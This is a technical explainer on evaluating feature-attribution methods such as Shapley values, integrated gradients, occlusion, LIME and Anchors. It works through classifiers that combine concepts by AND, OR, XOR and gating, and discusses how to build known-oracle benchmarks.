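# Evaluating feature-attribution methods on classifiers that combine several concepts

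## What does it mean for a classifier to combine several concepts?

A feature-attribution method explains a trained machine-learning model's output for a given input, such as a loan application or a photograph, by assigning each part of the input a number for its share in the result. People who build or audit models in medicine, finance and law use these numbers to check what a model relies on.

Attributing a classifier's output to parts of its input is easy when the classifier adds up separate pieces of evidence. It is harder when the output depends on two pieces occurring together, or when either of two is enough, because then neither piece has a fixed contribution. Researchers test attribution methods by comparing their scores with an oracle, a reference importance for each part of the input that they obtain independently of those methods.

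### Scores, features and concepts

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, usually by computing a score for each class and comparing the scores with one another or with a threshold. Most attribution methods explain the score. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function $f$ that turns $d$ input numbers into one number. For a model with several classes, they take $f$ to be the raw score of one class, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Unlike the raw score, the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, avoided probabilities for that reason when they searched for the image that best represents a class to a network.

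A feature is one unit that receives an attribution: a table column, a pixel, a word, or an internal unit of a network. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "has stripes". Sometimes one feature represents one concept, as in a table with a column headed "owns a house". In a photograph of a zebra, the stripes are spread across thousands of pixels, none of which is striped by itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, similarly distinguished the features a classifier uses from the parts a person can understand. Their explanations for images use patches of similar pixels, but they acknowledge that this fails for some concepts. For example, the presence or absence of a patch cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

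An attribution is a claim about how much one feature contributed to one score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction, relative to a second input that stands for absence. The claim is only about the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions can get substantially different attributions, especially when one model is a set of decision trees and the other is linear. An auditor who sees a high attribution for income can therefore conclude that this model used income, but not that income predicts repayment in the world.

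### The combination rules

A combination rule defines how concepts jointly determine the output. The table gives the output of five rules for two concepts $x$ and $y$, where 1 means present and 0 means absent.

| $x$ | $y$ | Weighted sum ($2x + y$) | AND | OR | XOR | Gating ($y$ switches $x$ off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
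| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lender that awards two points for a steady job and one for savings uses a weighted sum, in which the job adds two points whatever else is true of the applicant. A cash machine applies AND because it pays out only for a card together with the right PIN, so each is necessary but neither is enough alone. A fire alarm that rings for smoke or heat applies OR. When both are present they are redundant, since the alarm still rings if only one of them is removed. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end applies XOR if it is lit when exactly one switch is up. Flipping one switch turns the lamp on or off depending on the position of the other, so neither switch has a fixed direction of effect.

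*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes small networks with known rules, gives a medical example of gating. A normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, but a gate should switch off that effect if the patient has just taken a drug against fever. A gate can also change a concept's weight without cancelling it, as when salary counts differently towards a credit score for old and young clients. With yes-or-no concepts, a gate that switches another concept *on* has the same truth table as AND. It differs from AND only when the gated concept has degrees, as salary does.

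When the inputs $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, AND can be written as $xy$, OR as $x + y - xy$, XOR as $x + y - 2xy$, and the gate in the table as $x - xy$. All four contain the product $xy$, which statisticians call an interaction, and the weighted sum does not. The product depends on both inputs together, and most of the difficulty with attribution comes from having to divide it between them.

### The six-concept example

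A small classifier is enough to show the problem. It has six concepts, A to F, each carried by one feature with the value 1 or 0, and its score is

$$s = 3A + 2(B \text{ AND } C) + (D \text{ OR } E).$$

The classifier outputs "yes" when $s$ is at least 4. F is part of the input but not part of the score. Of the 64 possible inputs, 26 produce a "yes". All 26 contain A, because the other terms add up to at most 3. Each also contains at least one of D, E, or the pair B and C.

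When all six concepts are present, $s = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6$, and when none is, $s = 0$. How should the 6 points be divided?

A should get 3, since it adds 3 whatever else is present, and F should get 0. That leaves 3 of the 6 points in dispute. Removing B from the full input lowers the score from 6 to 4, and so does removing C or removing both. Measured by removal, B and C are therefore worth 2 each, but also only 2 together. Adding either one alone to the empty input gains nothing. Giving them one point each looks fair, but that split is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't come from the model's arithmetic.

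D and E behave the opposite way. Removing either one alone from the full input leaves the score at 6, but removing both lowers it by one point. Adding either one to an empty input raises the score by the full point. An auditor who removed only one feature at a time would therefore wrongly put D and E in the same class as F.

The answer also depends on whether we want to explain the score or the decision. Removing A from the full input lowers the score to 3 and changes the decision from "yes" to "no". Removing anything else on its own leaves the score at 4 or higher, so by this test A alone accounts for the decision, although it supplies only half the score.

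### Baselines

Most models cannot run with a value missing from their input, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for networks that recognise objects, and advise developers to check that the model's score on the baseline is near zero. Other common choices are the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image, or values drawn at random from the training set, in which case the baseline is a distribution.

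The choice of baseline changes the attributions. Sarpong and Commey work through the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, which is the AND rule with both concepts present. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients (defined below) attributes one half to each feature. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it attributes 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct for their baselines. A value of 0 also doesn't always mean absence. Lee and colleagues point out that a heart rate of 0 is itself a grave finding. In the six-concept example, the baseline is 0 for every concept, and there 0 does mean that the concept is absent.

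### Six attribution methods

In the formulas, $x$ is the input, $x_i$ its $i$-th feature and $x'$ the baseline.

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear score, the gradient with respect to a feature is that feature's weight. For a deep network, Simonyan and colleagues interpret it as the feature's weight in the best linear approximation near the input. Computing a gradient also requires a score defined for values between 0 and 1, and the product formulas above define one for AND, OR and the other combinations.

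Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's own value, so a feature at zero always gets zero:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Both methods can fail where the score has levelled off. Suppose a score climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, though the feature made all the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues used this case to motivate integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

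$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Its attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the six-concept example, they must therefore add up to 6 for the full input.

Occlusion, also called ablation, sets one feature to its baseline and records the loss:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

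In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square and watched how the classifier's output changed. The size of the square matters. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues tried several sizes on one picture, and only the larger squares highlighted its main subject.

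Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. They extend occlusion from one removal to every possible set of removals. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr),$$

which is the average gain from adding the feature, over all orders in which the features could arrive. Six features need 64 evaluations of the score, but the number doubles with each further feature, and beyond about twenty the exact calculation is generally out of reach. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which defines $v(S)$ as the score to expect when only the features in $S$ are known, and offered cheaper ways to estimate the result.

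LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches random groups of features off, records the scores, and fits a simple model $g$ to them:

$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \bigl( f(z) - g(z') \bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, and $z'$ records which parts of $x$ are still present in it (in this formula the prime does not mark a baseline). The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for alterations closer to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the attributions. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

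### One prediction or an average over many

All six formulas explain a single prediction. To describe a model as a whole, practitioners often average the attributions over many inputs, and these averages can differ considerably from the attributions for a single input. For example, removing D from the full input doesn't change the score, because E is still present. But D is present without E in a quarter of all 64 inputs, and removing it from those lowers the score by one point, so its average is 0.25. Calculated the same way, A averages 1.5, B and C average 0.5 each, and F stays at 0.

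Under XOR, a concept that raises the score on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half has an average signed effect of zero, even though it affects every input. For this reason, averages commonly use absolute values.

### Why an oracle is needed

In practice, attribution methods often contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution in their work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers also ran six methods on the same models. For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. On image patches, however, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means identical orderings.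 When the team asked practitioners how they settle conflicts between methods, 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no way of settling them.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement between attribution methods to two main causes, interactions between features, which arise when a classifier combines concepts, and statistical dependence between features. Without either, the methods agree. The paper's test model, $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, is close to the six-concept example, except that $X_2$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. With $X_2$ averaged out, $X_1$ has an effect of zero. With the other features in place, its effect is $3x_1x_2$. Restricting the analysis to inputs with $X_2 = 1$ made both calculations give $3x_1$.

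Sarpong and Commey argue, roughly, that disagreement between methods isn't a mistake, because methods with different baselines or different notions of absence answer different questions and shouldn't be expected to agree. That is a fair defence of the formulas, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model uses D when one method indicates that it does and another that it doesn't. Agreement wouldn't settle the question either, since two methods can both miss the same thing. To use an oracle, the evaluator must first specify the question, and the oracle then provides the answer.

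Human judgement is a poor substitute, because a plausible explanation can be wrong about the model. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a heat map that highlights the cow will look right to people but misrepresent how the network works. An accurate explanation can also look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME attributed its decisions to seemingly irrelevant words like "Posting" and "Host", but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

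A strange attribution on an ordinary trained model may mean that the method has failed or that the model has learned something strange. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably tell these apart. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so they know the rule before running any method.

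## What do attribution methods return when concepts are added, required together or interchangeable?

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to work out what each method returns for two yes-or-no concepts. Any rule that outputs 0 when both concepts are absent has the form

$$f(x, y) = ax + by + cxy.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the effects of $x$ and $y$ alone, and $c$ is the size of the interaction. All five combination rules have this form, and only the weighted sum has $c = 0$.

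### Both concepts present

For the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, occluding $x$ lowers the output from $a + b + c$ to $b$, so $x$ gets $a + c$. Gradient times input gives the same number, since the slope with respect to $x$ is $a + cy$ and both $x$ and $y$ are 1. The two methods agree because the formula is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed, so the slope times the change in $x$ equals the whole effect of removing $x$. Likewise, $y$ gets $b + c$. Each feature receives the full interaction, so the total counts $c$ twice.

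Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding $x$ first contributes $a$ and adding it second contributes $a + c$, so its Shapley value is $a + c/2$. Integrated gradients gives $x$ the same value. On the straight line from baseline to input, both features equal $\alpha$, so the slope with respect to $x$ is $a + c\alpha$, which averages $a + c/2$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

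| Rule | Output at $(1,1)$ | Occlusion; gradient times input | Shapley values; integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $2x + y$ | 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| AND, $xy$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| OR, $x + y - xy$ | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| XOR, $x + y - 2xy$ | 0 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gating, $x - xy$ | 0 | 0 and −1 | 1/2 and −1/2 |

The four methods agree only on the weighted sum. Under OR, occlusion and gradient times input give neither concept any credit, because the two are redundant. Under XOR, they give each concept −1, correctly indicating that removing either one would switch the output on. Shapley values and integrated gradients always add up to the change in output, but under XOR they give both concepts zero, the same score as a feature the model ignores. They also give identical attributions for AND and OR. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced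 integrated gradients, acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between features or the logic a network applies.

To distinguish these cases, a method has to report something about the pair of features, such as the coefficient $c$, which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) introduces a score of this kind, integrated Hessians, which measures how the effect of one feature changes with another along the path from the baseline. On a network trained to compute XOR, integrated gradients gave the same attributions when both features were on as when both were off. The pair score distinguished the two inputs because it was negative when both features were on.

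The match between Shapley values and integrated gradients depends on writing AND as $xy$. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that integrated gradients divide a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents. For example, $x^2y$ has the same truth table as $xy$, but integrated gradients give two thirds of the credit to $x$ and one third to $y$. Shapley values still give each feature half, because with this baseline they evaluate the model only at zeros and ones. A trained network may compute AND with any function that gives the right outputs for the four binary inputs, so its integrated gradients depend partly on how it behaves at inputs that never occur, such as $x = y = 1/2$.

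### What LIME recovers from the same rules

Suppose LIME tries all four combinations of two concepts and weights them equally. The slope it fits for concept $x$ is then the average output with $x$ present minus the average output with $x$ absent. This is $1/2 - 0 = 1/2$ for AND, $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ for OR, and $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$ for XOR. The intercepts for AND and OR differ, at $-1/4$ and $1/4$, but the attributions leave them out because an intercept belongs to no feature.

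In practice, LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. In the extreme case, where the empty input gets no weight, the fit passes exactly through the other three points, with slopes of 1 for AND, 0 for OR and −1 for XOR, the same as occlusion. The setting that controls how fast the weights fall with distance can therefore move LIME's slopes from one column of the table to the other.

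Unweighted LIME and Shapley values no longer agree for larger groups of concepts. When a rule requires three concepts together, Shapley values give each concept 1/3. Unweighted LIME gives each 1/4, because a concept makes a difference only in the quarter of cases where the other two are present. Its three slopes therefore no longer add up to the output.

### When an absent concept earns credit

XOR outputs 1 at the input $(x, y) = (1, 0)$. With a zero baseline, $y$ already has its baseline value, so setting it to the baseline never changes the output. The Shapley value of $y$ is therefore 0, and that of $x$ is 1.

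Suppose instead that an unknown feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $v(S)$ is the average output. With nothing known, the average is 1/2. Learning only $x = 1$ or only $y = 0$ leaves it at 1/2, and learning both raises it to 1. The feature learned second therefore adds 1/2, so each feature gets 1/4 when averaged over the two orders. The attributions sum to 1/2, the difference between the final output of 1 and the starting average of 1/2.

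Under the second definition, an absent concept can earn credit because its absence is informative. The staircase lamp is lit because one switch is up and the other is down, and a coin flip could have put the second switch up too, which would have turned the lamp off. The credit can also be negative. For AND at $(1, 0)$, the coin-flip Shapley values are 1/8 for $x$ and −3/8 for $y$, because the absence of $y$ makes the output 0. With the zero baseline, both values are 0.

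The plain gradient also highlights the missing concept in an AND, but for a different reason. At $(1, 0)$ the gradient is 0 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, because adding $y$ would satisfy the AND. Multiplying the gradient by the input reduces $y$'s score to 0, because $y$ is 0.

Filling in each unknown feature with a coin flip treats the features as independent. For dependent features, Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to average over the unknown ones. The first draws them regardless of the known features, and the second draws them from cases that match the known features. Suppose a model outputs $x$ and ignores $y$, in data where $y$ is always a copy of $x$. At $(1, 1)$, the first method gives 1/2 to $x$ and 0 to $y$. The second gives 1/4 to each, because knowing $y$ reveals $x$. An auditor who wants to know what the model computes should prefer the first, because it gives no credit to a feature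 the model ignores.

### The six-concept example, worked through

The score $3A + 2(B \text{ AND } C) + (D \text{ OR } E)$ is a sum of separate parts. With all six concepts present and a zero baseline, its attributions follow from the table.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values; integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Occlusion; gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

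The total of 7 is close to the true 6 only because two errors partly cancel. Double-counting the B–C pair adds 2, and leaving out the point from D and E subtracts 1. A sum near the right total is therefore weak evidence that the individual attributions are right. An unweighted LIME fit over all 64 combinations gives the same slopes as the Shapley values because no group in this example has more than two members.

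Coin-flip absence changes the vector to (1.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.125, 0.125, 0). The order stays the same, but B's score is now six times D's instead of twice. When D and E are left to chance, at least one of them is present three quarters of the time, so confirming that D is present adds little.

Explaining the decision instead of the score changes even the ranking of the concepts. If the concepts are added one at a time to an empty input, exactly one of them changes the decision to "yes" in each possible order. A is that concept in 70% of the orders, D and E in about 12% each, and B and C in about 3% each. These percentages are the Shapley values of the decision. D now ranks above B because D needs only A to produce a "yes", whereas B needs both A and C. An auditor who read the score's attributions as reasons for the decision would rank B and D in the wrong order.

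### Shapley values and logical relevance

Of these methods, only Shapley values have been the subject of a long-running dispute about whether they measure importance at all. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) started the dispute in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* by comparing Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it gives the same guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

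The "yes" for the full six-concept input has three abductive explanations: A with D, A with E, and A with B and C. Concepts A to E are therefore relevant and F is irrelevant. Unlike occlusion, this definition counts both members of an OR as relevant. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses similar minimal sets to specify which inputs a network trained on AND or XOR should need. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) note in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* that when a prediction has several explanations, showing one may be too little and showing all of them may be too much to understand. They propose three ways to combine the explanations into a score per feature.

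One might expect irrelevant features to have a Shapley value of zero and relevant ones a value other than zero. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that both expectations can fail at once, for some function of any even number of yes-or-no features from four upwards. Their smallest case combines AND with gating:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = \begin{cases} x_1 x_2 & \text{if } x_3 = 0 \\ x_1 & \text{if } x_3 = 1 \text{ and } x_4 = 0 \\ x_2 & \text{if } x_3 = 1 \text{ and } x_4 = 1 \end{cases}$$

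At the input $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ the output is 0. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 0 guarantees that output, and so does fixing $x_2 = 0$ and $x_4 = 1$. There are no other abductive explanations, so $x_4$ is relevant and $x_3$ is not. The exact Shapley values, with absence as a fair coin flip, come from the average change in output when each feature becomes known:

| Weight | Known before $x_3$ | Change from $x_3$ | Known before $x_4$ | Change from $x_4$ |
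|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | nothing | 1/8 | nothing | 0 |
| 1/12 | $x_1$ | 1/8 | $x_1$ | 1/8 |
| 1/12 | $x_2$ | 1/8 | $x_2$ | −1/8 |
| 1/12 | $x_4$ | 1/8 | $x_3$ | 0 |
| 1/12 | $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | $x_1, x_2$ | 0 |
| 1/12 | $x_1, x_4$ | 1/4 | $x_1, x_3$ | 1/4 |
| 1/12 | $x_2, x_4$ | 0 | $x_2, x_3$ | −1/4 |
| 1/4 | $x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 0 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding gives 1/12, or about 0.083, for the irrelevant $x_3$, and exactly 0 for the relevant $x_4$.

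The general proof replaces $x_1$ with any non-constant function of several features and $x_2$ with a copy of that function on its own separate features. The chosen input gives both copies the same values, and both output 0. Switching $x_3$ from 1 to 0 can never change the rule's output from 0 to 1, because the rule then requires both copies to output 1. If a set of features guarantees the output 0 with $x_3$ fixed at 1, it still does so with $x_3$ free, so no minimal set contains $x_3$. Yet fixing $x_3$ at 1 raises the rule's average output, and the Shapley value of $x_3$ is positive. The feature $x_4$ chooses between two identical copies, so its positive and negative contributions cancel in its Shapley value.

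This construction yields at least $2^{2^{(n-2)/2}} - 2$ such functions of $n$ features. For ten features that makes 65,534, a tiny share of the $2^{1024}$ possible functions, so the bound is little guide to how often the problem arises in practice. Better evidence comes from a follow-up by the same two researchers, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), which examined published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, 151 of the 768 possible inputs had at least one irrelevant feature with a larger absolute Shapley value than some relevant feature. In a textbook tree for judging ripeness, the count was 82 of 486. For two inputs to the meningitis tree, the type of area where the patient lived was relevant but had a Shapley value of exactly 0. The calculations treated all inputs as equally likely, which is not true of real patients, so these rates describe the trees more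 than their use in a clinic.

### The reply: a different question

The obvious reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. The function above depends on $x_3$: at $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, switching it to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. But $x_3$ is irrelevant at $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ because no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output there includes it. A Shapley value averages over situations in which other features are unknown, and in several of them, learning $x_3$ changes the expected output. In the six-concept example, by contrast, the score never depends on concept F, and Shapley values always give such a feature zero.

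In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) support this reading with a general argument. They define several ways for a feature to be irrelevant. For example, the function may never depend on the feature, or not depend on it near one input, or the feature may add no information about the outcome beyond the other features. They conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against one another only if the methods target the same notion. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example from feature selection, where three variables form a causal chain that ends in the outcome. The first variable adds nothing once the other two are known, but its Shapley value is positive because it is informative when it is added before them. D and E get their half points for the same reason.

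Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated the reply and rejected it. In their view, no reading of "importance" makes it harmless to give the largest score to a feature that plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction, as happens in some of their examples. They also point out that earlier advocates justified Shapley values by promising that a feature with no influence gets zero, but did not define influence. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a further example with only two features. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1, whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$. At $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 1/4.

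The Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero here because two changes cancel. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and learning it second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. Both sides of the dispute can accept this calculation. It shows that a zero can't be read as "the model didn't use this feature here", though a busy auditor is likely to read it that way. It doesn't refute the Shapley value as an average of changes.

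The popular reading also fails with a zero baseline. The four-feature function then outputs 0 for every set of known features, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always 0. All four features therefore score zero, including the three relevant ones.

The critics have also proposed a fix. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they suspected that the Shapley formula counts sets of features it should leave out. Létoffé and colleagues now keep the formula but change what it averages, setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the four-feature function, the new scores are 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6. For the six-concept "yes", they are the percentages computed above, with A at 70%. The two calculations agree in this case because adding a concept never turns a "yes" into a "no", so a set guarantees the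 output exactly when it suffices on its own.

Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so, as *Shapley Revisited* (2025) observes, no score that respects relevance can be fast to compute in general unless P equals NP. The tool that Létoffé and colleagues tested checks guarantees only against a sample of inputs. They compared its feature rankings with those of SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few features. The mean overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, about 0.2 or less on several larger tabular datasets, and 0 on images of handwritten digits.

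### LIME and Anchors on word rules

Two popular tools for explaining text classifiers also differ in this way. LIME estimates the average effects of words, whereas Anchors looks for the shortest set of words that almost guarantees the prediction, by default with 95% probability when other words are removed at random. An anchor therefore approximates an abductive explanation by sampling. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) ran both tools on restaurant and film reviews, using classifiers simple enough that the correct explanation was clear.

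When the classifier checked for one word, LIME and Anchors both identified it. They gave different results for the rule "(not AND bad) OR good", applied to a review that contained all three words. LIME gave "good" the largest weight, "not" and "bad" smaller equal weights, and the remaining words almost nothing. An unweighted linear fit over the three words gives the same order, with slopes of 3/4 for "good" and 1/4 each for "not" and "bad". Anchors returned only "good", as it did for a classifier that checked only for "good". Anchors is designed to find the shortest set of words that guarantees the prediction, so this result is correct, but it leaves out the "not AND bad" half of the rule.

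For the rule "very AND good", Anchors returned both words when a review contained "very" four times but only "good" when it contained "very" five times, although the classifier checks only whether "very" occurs at all. This happened because Anchors replaces each occurrence separately with probability 1/2, so at least one "very" remains in 93.75% of samples with four occurrences and 96.9% with five. Only the second figure exceeds the 95% threshold at which "good" alone counts as sufficient. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so repetition did not change its weights.

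Lopardo and Garreau also tested classifiers that add up word weights, where the true ranking of words is known. They scored each tool from 0 to 1 on how closely its selection matched an equally long list of the most important words. Anchors scored 0.67 on short restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on film reviews, and LIME scored higher. The comparison favours LIME because it is designed to rank words, while Anchors stops once it finds a sufficient set. In one of these classifiers, "good" had a weight of +5 and "love" a weight of −1, and Anchors left out "love", which wasn't needed for a positive prediction.

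LIME's longer list still doesn't show how the words combine. Under "(not AND bad) OR (very AND good)", an unweighted fit to a text with all four words gives each word a slope of 3/8. The slopes would be the same if the rule paired "not" with "good" and "very" with "bad".

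## What can serve as the known oracle?

Lopardo and Garreau knew that Anchors had left out half of a rule because they had written the rule themselves. Writing the rule is one of four ways to obtain an oracle, and each guarantees something different.

The most complete oracle is a rule written into a network's weights, as in the XAI-Units benchmark. The evaluator then knows what the network computes for every possible input, including those outside any dataset. However, a small hand-built network may behave differently from a large trained one.

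A transparent model, such as a regression with few non-zero weights or a small decision tree, learns from real data but is simple enough that anyone can check which features it uses. However, a tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and it cannot be used to test gradient methods.

Evaluators can also construct data in which only certain features predict the label. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed 16 image benchmarks with artificial oracles, most of which are of this kind. One benchmark consists of objects, such as dogs, pasted into scenes, such as bedrooms, with networks trained to name either the object or the scene. In others, the labels are tied to an added watermark. If nothing else in the image predicts the label, high accuracy shows that the network uses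 something in the marked region, but not which parts it uses or how it combines them.

The last source is intervention, which means removing a concept from the input and recording how much the output changes. The result is true of this model on this input, whether or not the model's prediction is right. But the model must still be able to handle the altered input. A grey hole in a photograph, for example, may change a network's output for reasons unrelated to the missing concept.

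### LIME's recall test

Ribeiro and colleagues used transparent models to test LIME in 2016. They took 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, and set aside 400 of each for testing. They trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree to label reviews as positive or negative from the words in them, and restricted both models to using at most ten words for any one review. The words a model used for a review were the oracle, which they called the "gold set". They scored explanations by recall, the share of gold words that an explanation included.

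Each explanation could include up to ten words. The experiment compared LIME with random choice and two other procedures. One, called Parzen, approximated the whole classifier with a smooth function and took its gradient. The other, a greedy procedure, removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both models on both datasets. Parzen's recall was low. The greedy procedure did about as well as Parzen on the regression but much worse on the tree, because changing one word at a time often left the tree's prediction unchanged.

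This can happen with a tree for "D OR E" that checks D first and checks E only if D is absent. When both are present, the tree checks only D. But removing D makes the tree check E and give the same output, so nothing leads the greedy procedure to pick D.

A second tree could check E first and give the same output for every input, but its gold set would be E instead of D. LIME uses only outputs, so apart from sampling noise it must return the same explanation for both trees. It can still reach full recall on both by naming D and E together, since recall doesn't penalise extra words when the gold set has fewer than ten. LIME's 90% recall is therefore good evidence that it seldom missed a word the model used, but weaker evidence about false alarms. The test did not measure the size or sign of the attributions.

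### The blame problem

An oracle that comes from the data describes the rule that produced the labels, but a network may learn a different rule that gives the same labels. If the attributions don't match the oracle, either the attribution method failed or the network learned a different rule, and we can't determine which from the score alone.

A standard task for graph networks, which classify structures made of linked nodes such as molecules, is to tell graphs that contain a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) from graphs that contain a ring. *DT+GNN* (2022) introduces a graph network made of decision trees, whose rule can be read. Trained on this task, the network learned to recognize only houses and classified ring graphs by the absence of a house. An evaluator who expected attributions to highlight the ring would mark down a method that correctly highlighted nothing in a ring graph.

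Even the house may be too large to serve as the oracle, since *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) warns of the opposite error, in which a trivial method, such as one that highlights whatever lies nearest, matches the expected answer without reflecting the network's reasoning.

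Human annotation has the same weakness when used as the oracle. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text. When they replaced the questions with blanks, the model kept its answer in 64.0% of cases. People would mark the question as essential, but a near-zero attribution for it could well be correct for this model.

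### Importance to the model and importance in the data

The blame problem arises from confusing the features a model uses with the features in the data that carry information about the outcome. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed how far the two can differ. They used data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years, with age, income, blood pressure and waist size as inputs. They left body mass index out of the model, although it was available.

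The model did not use body mass index, and Shapley values that fill in unknown features independently of the known ones gave it exactly zero credit. Shapley values that fill them in from matching cases gave it some credit, because it correlates with features the model does use. That credit is useful to an auditor who suspects that a model has reconstructed a forbidden feature from permitted ones.

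In another experiment, the team simulated patients' response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a regression that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The version that uses matching cases recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited correlated genes that the regression had left out, so a biologist looking for causes would prefer it.

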